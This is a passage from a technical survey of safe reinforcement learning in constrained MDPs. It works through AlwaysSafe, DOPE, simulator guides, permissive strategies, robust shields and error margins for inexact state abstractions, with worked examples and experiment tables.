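The second combination, $\pi_\alpha$, adjusts the planning budget to the current uncertainty. It starts with a budget factor $\beta = 1$ and repeats the following steps:

1. Solve the optimistic program with the budget $\beta\hat{c}$. If it has no solution, give up and return the abstract policy.
2. Calculate the highest expected cost $V_{\max}$ of the resulting full policy over all plausible models.
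3. If $V_{\max} \leq \hat{c}$, return the full policy. Otherwise replace $\beta$ with $\beta - \alpha(V_{\max} - \hat{c})/\hat{c}$.

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how strongly $\beta$ responds to an overspend. Only the planning budget shrinks. The test always uses the original one.

With $p$ between 0.8 and 1.0, the full policy takes $a$ in $s_{10}$ with probability $0.125\beta$, which is also its worst-case cost. For $\alpha = 0.5$, the update becomes

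$$\beta \leftarrow \beta - 0.5\,\frac{0.125\beta - 0.1}{0.1} = 0.375\beta + 0.5.$$

| Round | Budget factor $\beta$ | Worst-case cost ($p = 1$) | True cost ($p = 0.9$) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.109 | 0.098 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 0.828 | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.191 |
| Limit | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.19 |

The policy from the second round is already within the budget, but the agent can't know this without knowing $p$. The distance between $\beta$ and 0.8 shrinks to 0.375 times its previous value in each round but never reaches zero, so in exact arithmetic the loop never ends. A program therefore needs some tolerance. Simão and colleagues mention that one could accept a worst-case cost slightly above the budget, which makes the algorithm only approximately safe. To keep exact safety, one can instead have the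 update aim slightly below the budget. If it aims for a cost of 0.099 while the test still uses 0.1, the loop stops in the fifth round with $\beta \approx 0.796$.

The result also depends on the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the loop reaches exactly 0.8 after one update. With $\alpha = 1$, it overshoots to 0.75 and stops there, and the policy earns about 0.184.

The limiting policy, which earns 0.19, is the one that passed the worst-state bound earlier, because that bound also allows for $p = 1$. Learning helps by shrinking the interval of plausible values for $p$. In general, the limiting policy takes $a$ with probability 0.1 divided by the highest plausible $p$. With a margin of 0.01 around 0.9, this gives a reward of about 0.199.

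### What the theorems cover

The main theorem in *AlwaysSafe* is that an agent using $\pi_A$, $\pi_T$ or $\pi_\alpha$ has zero constraint regret with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for any $\delta$ fixed in advance. It assumes that the abstraction is cost-preserving, the agent knows the abstract model exactly, and $\Xi$ contains the true transition function with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The theorem follows because each episode's policy is either the abstract policy, which is safe, or a full policy that stays within the budget in every model in $\Xi$, including the true one.

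Simão and colleagues prove no theorem about performance. They conjecture that an agent following $\pi_G$ in every episode has bounded performance regret, as OptCMDP does, since both make the same assumptions. A proof would not show how well AlwaysSafe performs, because $\pi_G$ can exceed the budget and the safe variants follow other policies. The claim that $\pi_\alpha$ eventually becomes optimal therefore depends on experiments.

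### Three experiments

Simão and colleagues tested the algorithm on three small problems and averaged the results over 100 runs of each. They compared it with OptCMDP and, in the first two problems, with a method they call AbsOptCMDP, which uses the abstract model but follows $\pi_G$ without testing it. They set $\alpha$ to 0.5.

| | Three-state problem | Six-state example | Cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
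| Steps per episode | 6 | 2 | 15 |
| Budget | 3 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Episodes | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Abstraction | one state | drops $y$ | merges nothing |
| $\pi_G$ without a test | optimal, no violations | over budget | not run separately |
| $\pi_A$ | safe, not optimal | safe, not optimal | safe |
| $\pi_T$ | safe, not optimal | safe, always uses $\pi_A$ | not run separately |
| $\pi_T$ planning for 90% of the budget | safe, not optimal | safe, not optimal | not run separately |
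| $\pi_\alpha$ | safe and optimal | safe and optimal | not run separately |

In the three-state problem, where moving has a cost of 1 and staying has a cost of 0, OptCMDP collected more reward than the best policy within the cost limit because it exceeded that limit. The untested full policy caused no violations here, although nothing guaranteed this. $\pi_\alpha$ was the only safe variant to reach the optimum, after a cautious early phase in which it collected less reward than the abstract policy.

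The six-state results, with $p = 0.9$, follow the pattern of the calculations above. The full policy never passed the plain test. With a planning budget of 90 per cent, the agent switched to the full policy after about 500 episodes but remained below the optimum. The tightened policy was again the only one to reach the optimum safely.

In the cliff problem, each move has a reward of $-1$, and falling off the cliff has a reward of $-100$ and returns the agent to the start. The best policy within the budget chooses at random between a 9-move path with a cost of 4 and an 11-move path with no cost. OptCMDP exceeded the budget for hundreds of episodes, while AlwaysSafe never did and had lower performance regret.

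That comparison is uneven. The abstraction merges nothing here, so the abstract model contains the whole transition function. AlwaysSafe therefore had to learn only the rewards, while OptCMDP also had to learn the transitions and costs. The experiment shows that knowing the transitions helps an agent avoid the cliff, but it provides little evidence about abstraction.

Simão later added two problems. The first was a version of the fuel taxi with a budget of zero, so multiplying the budget by $\beta$ changed nothing and the tightening loop could not work. The abstract policy never ran out of fuel but could not complete the task well, because the abstract model leaves out the passenger. The untested full policy learned the task but violated the constraint in early episodes. The second was a chain of 20 steps with a large reward at the end, which requires persistent exploration. There $\pi_\alpha$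 found the best policy without exceeding the budget, while ordinary Q-learning did not find it.

Simão also examined the cautious start of $\pi_\alpha$. When uncertainty is large, the loop may have to lower $\beta$ so far that the full policy earns less than the abstract one. Setting a lower limit on $\beta$ prevents this, because the agent returns to the abstract policy as soon as $\beta$ reaches the limit. In the three-state problem, a limit near 0.9 gave the lowest performance regret over 300 episodes, 42.6, compared with 210.5 for following the abstract policy throughout. A limit of 0.99 did worse than no limit, because the agent kept using the abstract policy for too long. In the six-state example, any limit up to 0.8 worked well. Simão describes how to choose the limit in a principled way as an open question.

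### How wide the intervals have to be

The experiments did not use intervals that satisfy the theorem. Simão states that the ones used were tighter than the theoretical intervals and did not depend on $\delta$. For $n$ observations of a state and action, the margin for a transition with estimated probability $\hat{P}$ was

$$\frac{1}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\hat{P}(1 - \hat{P})}{n}}.$$

The second term is one standard error, so intervals this narrow will miss the true value fairly often. With an estimate of 0.9 and 100 observations, the margin is 0.04.

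Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, use an interval that does come with a guarantee. Its margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\hat{P}(1 - \hat{P})L}{n}} + \frac{14L}{3n}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2|S||A|HK}{\delta}.$$

For the six-state example with 5,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.1$, $L$ is about 14.7. After 100 observations the margin is still more than 0.9, so the estimate is almost useless to the agent. Reducing the margin to 0.04 takes about 6,300 observations, more than the number of episodes in the experiment. An agent with a real guarantee would therefore have approached the optimum much more slowly. The published curves are also averages over 100 runs, which could hide an occasional violation in a single run.

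Bura and colleagues reran AlwaysSafe on a version of the three-state problem, with 20 runs, and kept each algorithm's original intervals. AlwaysSafe again caused no violations, but its regret did not slow to growth proportional to $\sqrt{K}$, the rate that theory suggests, with either $\pi_T$ or $\pi_\alpha$ within the episodes shown. Regret was lower with $\pi_\alpha$. Wider intervals probably explain part of the difference from the original results, in which $\pi_\alpha$ reached the optimum within 100 episodes.

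### Starting from a known safe policy

Bura and colleagues describe AlwaysSafe's tightening loop as a heuristic and its performance regret as unknown. Their own algorithm, DOPE, has a proven regret bound but requires different prior knowledge: the agent must know a baseline policy that is strictly within the budget and that policy's expected cost $\bar{C}_b$. DOPE needs no abstract model and can learn the costs along with everything else.

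DOPE follows the baseline for a fixed number of episodes. After that, it solves an optimistic program much like OptCMDP's but with inflated costs. If $e_C$ is the margin for the cost estimate $\hat{C}$, the planner uses

$$\hat{C}(s, a) + e_C(s, a) + H \sum_{s'} e_P(s, a, s').$$

The last term covers the error in the transition probabilities. Each unit of probability assigned to the wrong next state adds an error of at most $H$ to the estimated remaining cost, since each step costs at most 1. Inflated costs discourage the agent from trying unfamiliar actions, so DOPE also raises the rewards for those actions above their estimates from the data. DOPE needs no separate worst-case test because the inflated costs offset any optimism about transitions.

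With probability at least $1 - 5\delta$, every policy DOPE uses is within the budget, and with at least the same probability its performance regret grows no faster than

$$\frac{|S| H^3}{\hat{c} - \bar{C}_b}\sqrt{|A| K},$$

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The gap between the budget and the baseline's cost also determines how long the agent must follow the baseline, which is on the order of $|S|^2 |A| H^4 / (\hat{c} - \bar{C}_b)^2$ episodes. In the six-state example, always taking $b$ is a safe baseline with zero cost, so the gap is 0.1. The formula then gives $36 \times 2 \times 16 / 0.01 = 115{,}200$ episodes, before constants and logarithms, for a problem with two steps. Actual learning may need far fewer, but the guarantee relies on a waiting period of this order.

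*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) makes the same assumption about a baseline for its zero-violation guarantee, but shows that the agent need not know the baseline's exact cost. It also considers an agent that knows only that some policy achieves a certain cost below the budget, but not which one. This agent can't avoid violations from the start, so the paper guarantees only a limit on the total violation.

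Bura and colleagues computed the baselines in their experiments by solving the true problem with a fifth of the budget, which a real agent could not do. An abstract cost model could supply a baseline instead. The recursion for the lowest expected cost gives a block-constant policy and its exact cost in the full model. If that cost is strictly below the budget, the policy meets DOPE's assumption. An engineer who can write down the cost dynamics could therefore have both a safe start and a proven regret bound. AlwaysSafe's theorems require only a cost-preserving abstraction, and factored structure is one way to find such an abstraction, although Bura and colleagues say that AlwaysSafe works only for factored problems.

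### Learned models and guides from simulators

Later methods for larger problems use statistical models instead of transition counts but keep the same logic. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) divides the problem into estimating a pessimistic set of safe policies, improving the policy only within that set, and expanding the set. The six-state example has a simple version of each step. When $p$ could be as high as 1, the agent can only trust policies that take $a$ in $s_{10}$ with probability at most 0.1. It picks the best of these, and as data lower the highest plausible $p$ towards 0.9, the limit rises towards 0.111. AlwaysSafe starts with an exact cost model for its blocks, so it always has a safe policy to fall back on, but an agent that learns its whole model from data needs some other reason to trust its first policy.

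In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) first train a policy, the "guide", in a simulator. They give it no information about the eventual task and reward it for moving around while keeping its cost within a limit. It may break that limit during training, since accidents in a simulator do no harm. The guide then helps a second policy, the "student", learn the real task.

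A state abstraction maps each real state to a simulator state and can drop details that matter only for the task, such as the position of the goal. Yang and colleagues assume that both environments have the same actions, that the simulator's cost limit is no higher than the real one, and that real states mapped to the same simulator state have the same expected future cost for each action, under every policy. This last assumption is $Q^\pi$-irrelevance with cost in place of reward. They prove that, under these assumptions, a policy that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real environment. The guide corresponds to AlwaysSafe's abstract policy, and the student corresponds to its full policy.

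The theorem covers only the guide, but the agent mixes the guide's policy with the student's. In the more successful version, the student acts until the first unsafe event, and then the guide acts for the rest of the episode. Each unsafe event has a cost of 1, so the student can add at most 1 before the switch. If the guide's expected remaining cost is at most $d$ from every state, the mixture's expected cost is at most $1 + d$. To guarantee a budget, one would have to train the guide to a limit at least 1 lower, and this argument gives no guarantee for budgets below 1.

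Yang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated navigation tasks, with 10 runs of each. Only this method and one with access to an expert already trained on the real task stayed safe throughout training. Continuing to train a pre-trained policy did not prevent violations. A version that gradually shifted control from guide to student, regardless of what happened in the episode, was not safe in all three tasks. Yang and colleagues note that the guide may be of no use if the cost function changes between the simulator and the real environment. AlwaysSafe has the same weakness if its abstract model is wrong, because both the abstract policy and the test of the full policy use that model's costs.

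## Fixing the permitted actions before planning

AlwaysSafe computes a policy first and then tests it. A designer can instead first use a model of the risk to decide which actions the agent may take in each state, and then let a planner or learner choose freely among them. If every policy that keeps to the permitted actions is safe, the designer doesn't have to test the chosen policy.

In the six-state example, a plain list of permitted actions is very restrictive. With $p = 0.9$, the list has to exclude $a$ in $s_{10}$, because a policy that always takes it is far over the budget. The list can permit both actions in $s_{11}$, because always taking $a$ there incurs a cost of only 0.1. The best policy within this list is the best deterministic one, which always takes $b$ and earns half of what the budget allows.

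### Permissive strategies

A permissive strategy gives a set of permitted actions for each state. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) computes such strategies for a robot that knows all the transition probabilities but learns how much fuel or energy an action uses only by taking it. The safety requirement is an upper limit $\lambda$ on the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

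Their program looks for a set of permitted actions, at least one per state, together with a number $h(s)$ for each state such that

$$h(s_{\text{start}}) \leq \lambda, \qquad h(s) = 1 \text{ in bad states}, \qquad h(s) \geq \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s') \text{ for every permitted } a.$$

The last condition ensures that the expected value of $h$ cannot rise, whichever permitted actions the agent takes. Since $h$ is 1 in a bad state, the probability of reaching a bad state is at most the starting value of $h$.

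Junges and colleagues do this calculation in the full model, but it would also work in an abstract one. If the states in each block are either all bad or all not bad, and have the same probabilities of reaching each block, $h$ can have a single value per block, and the inequality then holds in every full state. The resulting set of permitted actions is safe for every full policy that keeps to it, including policies that distinguish between merged states. This guarantee doesn't require the policy's occupancies, which would be needed to calculate its exact cost.

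Fixing the permitted actions is difficult because combining safe policies can produce an unsafe one. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses between $a$ and $b$ in one state and between $c$ and $d$ in another, and the probability of reaching the bad state is limited to 0.3. Choosing $a$ and $c$ leads to the bad state with probability 0.36, and the other three combinations are safe. Each of the four actions belongs to some safe policy, but a strategy that permits all four also permits the unsafe combination. To exclude it, the strategy has to forbid $a$ or $c$, which also rules out a safe policy. One could instead list the forbidden combinations, but Junges and colleagues show that their number can grow exponentially with the number of states.

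They therefore work through a series of permissive strategies. The robot learns the lowest-cost policy within the first one. If that policy costs too much and is not provably optimal, the program excludes it, computes another strategy and repeats the process. The program judges optimality by comparing the policy's cost with the lowest cost of any policy, safe or not.

On a 625-state grid where a robot has to avoid a wandering janitor, the first strategy already contained a policy with the optimal cost of 88.6, but the lower bound of 84 was too loose to prove that it was optimal. On a 1,495-state problem where an explorer has to keep in radio contact, the best policy found after seven rounds cost 78.2, against an optimum of 72.9. The lower bound was still 0.42, because an explorer that never communicates uses very little energy.

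Randomising which actions are permitted can help. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (2015) measures how restrictive a strategy is by adding up penalties for the actions it forbids, and proves that randomised strategies can sometimes meet a requirement at a lower penalty than any deterministic one. In the six-state example, permitting $a$ in $s_{10}$ on a random ninth of visits caps the probability of taking it there at 1/9. If $a$ is also forbidden in $s_{11}$, the permitted set contains the best policy.

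### A budget shared between states and steps

Those caps are right only because the designer knew both $p$ and the rewards. Write $x$ and $y$ for the probabilities of taking $a$ in $s_{10}$ and $s_{11}$. With $p = 0.9$, a policy is within the budget if

$$0.9x + 0.1y \leq 0.1.$$

The best policy has $x = 1/9$ and $y = 0$. A policy with $x = 0$ and $y = 1$ also has a cost of exactly 0.1, and it would be better if the rewards for $a$ and $b$ in $s_{11}$ were swapped and $a$ earned nothing in $s_{10}$. Separate caps that allow both policies would have to be 1/9 for $x$ and 1 for $y$, but then a policy could reach both caps and have a cost of 0.2. Separate caps can't express that the budget allows more of $a$ in one state only if the agent takes less of it in the other.

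Uncertainty about $p$ lowers the caps further. If the designer knows only that $p$ lies between 0.8 and 1.0, the cap on $a$ in $s_{10}$ can be at most 0.1, and the same cap is safe in $s_{11}$. The best policy within these caps is the cautious one from earlier, which earns 0.19 instead of 0.20 if $p$ is really 0.9.

If the cap is fixed in advance, the agent can't raise $x$ to 1/9 even if it later learns the true value of $p$. The loss is small here because the true value, 0.9, is close to the worst case. If the designer had allowed for every $p$ from 0.1 to 1.0 and the true value was 0.5, the cap would still be 0.1, half of what the budget allows.

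The same problem arises over time. Suppose an agent acts ten times, its total accident risk must not exceed 0.1, and a risky action causes an accident with probability 0.1. The action is useful at only one step, which the agent recognises when it comes. A designer who doesn't know which step that will be and treats all ten alike can permit the risky action with a probability of only about 0.1 at each. The agent will therefore probably be unable to take the action when it is useful. An agent that keeps track of the risk it has already taken could take the action with certainty at that step and at no other, for a total risk of exactly 0.1.

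### Shields with a risk allowance

A shield blocks unsafe choices while the agent acts. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) describe a shield for which the designer specifies a safety requirement, such as never entering a hazard, and a limit on the probability of violating it. The limit has to hold under the worst transition probabilities in a given set.

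The shield first needs a number $\beta(\bar{s})$ for each block, which is an upper bound on the violation probability that the agent can achieve from there in the worst case. (For requirements that depend on earlier events, the abstract state also includes a record of those events.) The agent then carries an allowance $r$, which starts at the overall limit. Along with each action $a$, it chooses an allowance $v(\bar{s}')$ for every block it might reach next, never lower than $\beta(\bar{s}')$. The shield permits any random choice of $a$ and $v$ that satisfies

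$$\mathbb{E}_{(a, v)}\Big[\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(\bar{s}, a)} \sum_{\bar{s}'} P(\bar{s}')\, v(\bar{s}')\Big] \leq r,$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\bar{s}, a)$ is the set of possible distributions over next blocks. A violation uses up an allowance of 1, and the expected allowance never rises, so the probability of a violation stays within the limit. In the ten-step example, the agent keeps its allowance of 0.1 until the useful moment. Taking the risky action then uses all of it, since $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$, and the agent has to act safely from then on.

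The abstraction may merge two states under the following conditions:

- they have the same labels (the facts that the safety requirement refers to),
- they have the same available actions, and
- for each action, they have the same set of possible distributions over next blocks.

This closely resembles the cost-preserving condition, with labels in place of costs and sets in place of single probabilities. Using sets makes the third condition easier to meet. If two states both have a success probability somewhere between 0.8 and 1.0, the abstraction can merge them even if the true values are 0.85 and 0.95, because the shield allows for the worst case in each state separately.

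Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield is safe. They also prove that for every safe policy, some policy that obeys the shield earns almost as much reward, or exactly as much if $\beta$ is exact. This second theorem requires that each possible sequence of blocks and actions corresponds to only one sequence of full states. Most useful abstractions fail this requirement because they merge states to leave the differences between them out of the small model.

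The six-state example fails it too. Suppose that taking $a$ at the second step counts as a violation and that the designer knows $p = 0.9$. A shield on the full model lets the agent assign an allowance of 1/9 to $s_{10}$ and none to $s_{11}$, so it permits the best policy. A shield on the three-state model has a single allowance of 0.1 for the merged block, so the agent can earn at most 0.19, even though $p$ is known.

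When the transition probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use samples to estimate an interval for each one. Here they do assume that merged states agree exactly in the true model. The samples can come from a simulator of the abstraction alone, so unlike AlwaysSafe, the method doesn't need the exact abstract probabilities in advance. But sampling can't prove that a transition is impossible, so the designer must either know which transitions can occur or assume a minimum probability for those that can.

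The experiments covered two variants each of a media-streaming problem, a gridworld and Pacman, with 95 per cent confidence in the intervals as a whole. Agents with robust shields met the required safety level, and their rewards rose as more samples narrowed the intervals. With too few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. Shields built from point estimates often earned good rewards but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, averaged over three seeds, which is too few to measure a small violation probability accurately. The evidence that the robust shields are safe therefore comes more from the theorem than from these measurements.

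### Verified abstract policies with room for choice

Another approach fixes a single abstract policy and leaves only the details to the learner. Mason, Calinescu and colleagues (2017), in *Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies*, use the example of a robot that collects flags in a building where cameras watch some of the doorways. The full model has 14,976 states, while the abstract model has 448 because it includes only the robot's current room or hall and the flags it has collected. The actions in the abstract model are moves from one room or hall to another.

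The robot has to reach the exit with probability at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average. Mason and colleagues randomly generated 10,000 abstract policies and tested each one with a model checker, a program that computes such probabilities exactly. Only 14 satisfied both requirements. The designer picks one of these, and the learner may take only low-level actions that are consistent with that policy. If the policy never enters room A, for example, the robot can't step north from the square outside that room's door. The robot still has to learn where the flags are and where to cross each doorway. The table compares three of the restricted learners with an unrestricted one.

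| | Probability of reaching the exit | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted learner | 0.72 | 4.01 |
| Abstract policy A | 0.90 | 2.85 |
| Abstract policy B | 0.81 | 3.62 |
| Abstract policy C | 0.78 | 4.50 |

The restricted learners' results matched the model checker's calculations. These learners needed 100,000 episodes, compared with 20 million for the unrestricted learner. The robot also earned more reward with policy C.

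But the guarantee applies only once learning has succeeded. At room A, a camera detects the robot with probability 0.18 if the robot crosses the doorway in direct view and 0.06 if it crosses at the edge. The abstract model uses 0.06, on the assumption that the robot will learn to cross at the edge. A robot that enters and leaves room A at the edge escapes detection with probability $0.94^2 \approx 0.88$. In direct view the probability is $0.82^2 \approx 0.67$, which already breaks the first requirement. Mason and colleagues acknowledge that a suboptimal learned policy may be unsafe. In a companion paper, *Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017), they add that the abstract model must be complete and accurate, and they plan to let the learner correct it when the two differ.

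In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) use the worst case instead. They study systems with continuous states, such as a car that has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. Each abstract state is a region of the state space, and each abstract action is a small set of control inputs, such as a range of steering angles and speeds. The abstract model is an interval model whose intervals are wide enough to cover every state in the region and every input in the set.

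A model checker finds the abstract policy with the highest worst-case probability of success. Riccardi and colleagues prove that this probability is a lower bound on the success probability of every policy that picks its inputs from the chosen sets, even if it picks different inputs in different states of the same region. They choose the inputs with model predictive control, which plans a few steps ahead, applies the first input and then plans again. The planning uses a simplified model and may occasionally find no solution, but the guarantee still holds because it covers any input in the set.

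They compared this with an ordinary abstraction that has one input per action, on three standard problems: a mass pushed along a line, an underpowered car on a hill and a steered car. They measured performance by combining distance from the target with control effort, averaged over 100 simulations.

| | Guaranteed success, single inputs | Guaranteed success, input sets | Average cost, single inputs | Average cost, input sets |
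|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a line | 0.999 | 0.898 | 141.21 | 124.79 |
| Car on a hill | 0.991 | 0.987 | 192.80 | 90.96 |
| Steered car | 0.997 | 0.992 | 1770.68 | 1729.71 |

The car on the hill gains a lot with almost no loss in guaranteed probability, but for the mass on a line, a 12 per cent saving lowers that probability by a tenth. Larger sets can give worse results. With the largest sets tested for the steered car, the guaranteed probability fell to 0.121 and the cost was higher than with single inputs. Planning can also be slow, taking about 7 seconds per step for the car on the hill.

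### Restricting compared with checking

The main advantage of a permitted set is that safety doesn't depend on the quality of the planner. If the risk model is sound, the guarantee holds even if the planner is a half-trained neural network or has failed to find a solution. It also covers the learner's exploration, which a check on the final policy would not. AlwaysSafe covers exploration too, but only by running a new test before each episode and keeping a safe policy in reserve. Because a permitted set doesn't depend on the reward, a designer can reuse it when the task changes, whereas a new policy needs a new check.

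When the permitted actions are fixed before planning, the guarantee has to hold for the worst policy they allow, so it can understate how well the chosen policy does. Riccardi and colleagues report 0.898 for the mass on a line, but the policy that the controller actually follows may do much better, and a separate analysis of that policy might show it. Similarly, in the six-state example, the fixed cap of 0.1 rules out the policy that takes $a$ in $s_{10}$ with probability 1/9, which a check using $p = 0.9$ would accept. While $p$ is known only to lie between 0.8 and 1.0, a sound check also has to reject that policy, so the cap is no more restrictive than the check. A designer could therefore use the cap during learning and replace it with a check of the finished policy once the data have narrowed the range of $p$.

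## Inexact abstractions: error margins, intervals and games

The exact results so far require merged states to have the same costs and the same probabilities of reaching each block. Real abstractions often meet this requirement only approximately. For example, two merged streets with different gradients drain a taxi's battery at different rates, and a failure rate from a test bench is only an estimate. A check can still be sound if it allows for these differences, but averaging the values isn't enough.

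Suppose an episode has one action, which costs 1 in state $u$ and nothing in state $v$. An abstraction that merges the two states with equal weights gives the action a cost of 0.5. If the agent starts in $u$ with probability 0.9, the true expected cost is 0.9. With a budget of 0.6, the policy passes the check even though its true expected cost is 1.5 times the budget. In general, no fixed weights give the correct expected cost for every policy.

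Averaging transition probabilities can cause worse errors. Schmidt and colleagues give a model in which an agent can reach a goal with probability at most 0.6. Merging two of the model's states with equal weights lowers this maximum to 0.5, and adding a third state to the merged group raises it to 1.

In one small model, action $b$ reaches the goal with probability 0.4 from state 0 and 0.6 from state 1, and otherwise leads to a trap that the agent can never leave. Action $a$ takes the agent from state 0 to state 1, so the best plan from state 0 is $a$ and then $b$. If states 0 and 1 are merged into a block, $b$ succeeds with an average probability of 0.5, and $a$ has no effect because the agent stays in the block. If the block also includes the trap, $b$ succeeds with probability 1/3 and otherwise leaves the agent in the block. An agent that keeps trying $b$ is then certain to reach the goal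 in the abstract model, because that model no longer contains a separate trap.

### An error margin for block-constant policies

For a sound check, the designer needs to know how far the full states can differ from their blocks. Let $\varepsilon_C$ be the largest difference between $C(s, a)$ and $\bar{C}(\phi(s), a)$ over all states and actions. For transitions, write

$$P_\phi(\bar{s}' \mid s, a) = \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar{s}')} P(s' \mid s, a)$$

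for the probability of moving from $s$ into the block of $\bar{s}'$. Let $\varepsilon_P$ be the largest total variation distance between $P_\phi(\cdot \mid s, a)$ and $\bar{P}(\cdot \mid \phi(s), a)$. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.001, the two models never disagree by more than 0.001 about the chance of landing in any given set of blocks.

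Assume that costs lie between 0 and 1, and take a block-constant policy. Let $D_t$ be the largest difference at step $t$ between its cost-to-go $V(s, t)$ in the full model and $\bar{V}(\phi(s), t)$ in the abstract one. Subtracting one recursion from the other leaves three terms for each action:

$$\begin{aligned}
& C(s, a) - \bar{C}(\phi(s), a) \\
&+ \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\big[V(s', t+1) - \bar{V}(\phi(s'), t+1)\big] \\
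&+ \sum_{\bar{s}'} \big[P_\phi(\bar{s}' \mid s, a) - \bar{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \phi(s), a)\big]\,\bar{V}(\bar{s}', t+1).
\end{aligned}$$

The cost term is at most $\varepsilon_C$, and the middle term is at most $D_{t+1}$. The last term comes from assigning a probability of at most $\varepsilon_P$ to the wrong blocks. With $H - t$ actions still to come, the costs-to-go of any two blocks differ by at most $H - t$, so this term is at most $(H - t)\,\varepsilon_P$. Therefore

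$$D_t \leq D_{t+1} + \varepsilon_C + (H - t)\,\varepsilon_P,$$

and $D_{H+1} = 0$. Adding up over the steps gives the error margin for the whole episode:

$$\big|V_C^\pi - \bar{V}_C^{\bar{\pi}}\big| \leq H\varepsilon_C + \frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,\varepsilon_P,$$

where $\bar{V}_C^{\bar{\pi}}$ is the expected cost in the abstract model. The table shows the margin when both errors are 0.001.

| Steps | Part from costs | Part from transitions | Margin |
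|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.95 | 5.05 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 499.5 | 500.5 |

The designer subtracts the margin from the budget. With 100 steps and a budget of 10, a policy passes if its abstract cost is at most 4.95. If its abstract cost is above 15.05, its true cost must exceed the budget. Between these values, the check is inconclusive. With 1,000 steps, a policy can pass only if the budget is at least 500.5, more than half of the largest possible cost. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the margin is 0.5 and the reduced budget is 0.1, so the policy correctly fails.

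Small transition errors can make the abstract cost wrong by nearly as much as the formula allows. Suppose the agent in the abstract model always stays in a block where actions cost 0. In the full model, it has a probability of 0.001 at each step of moving to a state it can't leave, where every action costs 1. Over 100 steps, the abstract cost is 0 but the true expected cost is about 4.79, close to the formula's limit of 4.95 for transition errors.

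Over 1,000 steps the true cost is about 368, well below 499.5. The formula is loose here because it adds up the errors from every step as if the agent could leave the free block many times. Counting only the first departure replaces the transition part of the margin with

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \big[1 - (1 - \varepsilon_P)^{t-1}\big],$$

which lowers the total margin at 1,000 steps to about 369.

The margin is much smaller if the cost counts only the first violation, so that the expected total is the probability of a violation. The cost-to-go is then never more than 1, and the margin is $H\varepsilon_C + (H-1)\,\varepsilon_P$. With both errors at 0.001, this is 0.199 for 100 steps. For 1,000 steps it is 1.999, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1.

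### Policies that vary within a block, and where the errors come from

The margin also applies to a policy that distinguishes between merged states, if we compare it with its induced abstract policy. The two policies take each action equally often within a block, given the same chance of being there, so only the errors in costs and transitions remain:

$$V_C^\pi - \bar{V}_C^{\bar{\pi}} = \sum_{t} \sum_{s, a} y_t(s, a)\Big[C(s, a) - \bar{C}(\phi(s), a) + \sum_{\bar{s}'} \big(P_\phi(\bar{s}' \mid s, a) - \bar{P}(\bar{s}' \mid \phi(s), a)\big)\bar{V}(\bar{s}', t+1)\Big].$$

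The bracket is at most $\varepsilon_C + (H-t)\,\varepsilon_P$ in size, and the occupancies at each step add up to 1. As in the exact case, computing the induced policy requires the full policy's occupancies. Without them, the designer can add the margin to the worst-state bound $U$.

The designer also needs a value for $\varepsilon_P$, which often comes from an assumption about how smoothly the system behaves. To bound how much gridding can affect the safety of their controllers, Schmid and colleagues assume that moving the current state by a distance $d$ changes the probability density of the next state by at most $hd$ at any point, for some constant $h$. The total variation distance is then at most $hd$ times the volume of the state space. Halving the width of the grid cells halves this bound but, in two dimensions, requires four times as many cells. The margin grows with the square of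 the horizon, so keeping the same margin for an episode twice as long requires cells about a quarter as wide, or 16 times as many in two dimensions.

Total variation treats all blocks as equally different. An abstract model that puts the taxi one street away from its true position has the same error as one that puts it across town. Bisimulation metrics, which Schmidt and colleagues list among the extensions of exact merging, instead measure how much the difference matters for later cost. For a finite horizon, one can compute such a metric backwards from $d_{H+1} = 0$:

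$$d_t(s_1, s_2) = \max_a \Big[\big|C(s_1, a) - C(s_2, a)\big| + \mathcal{W}_{t+1}\big(P(\cdot \mid s_1, a), P(\cdot \mid s_2, a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{W}_{t+1}$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, where $d_{t+1}$ gives the distance between states. If a cost-preserving abstraction merges two states, the distance between them is 0.

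The metric bounds the difference between the lowest achievable costs from two states, but not the difference between their costs under a given policy, because the policy may act quite differently in two states that are close together. Abel and colleagues' bounds for approximate abstractions don't cover a given policy either, since they limit only the reward lost by planning in the small model.

### Interval models

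An error margin describes the whole model with two numbers, so one badly matched block raises the margin for every policy, including policies that never go there. An interval model records the differences block by block. For each block, action and next block, it gives the lowest and highest transition probability among the block's members:

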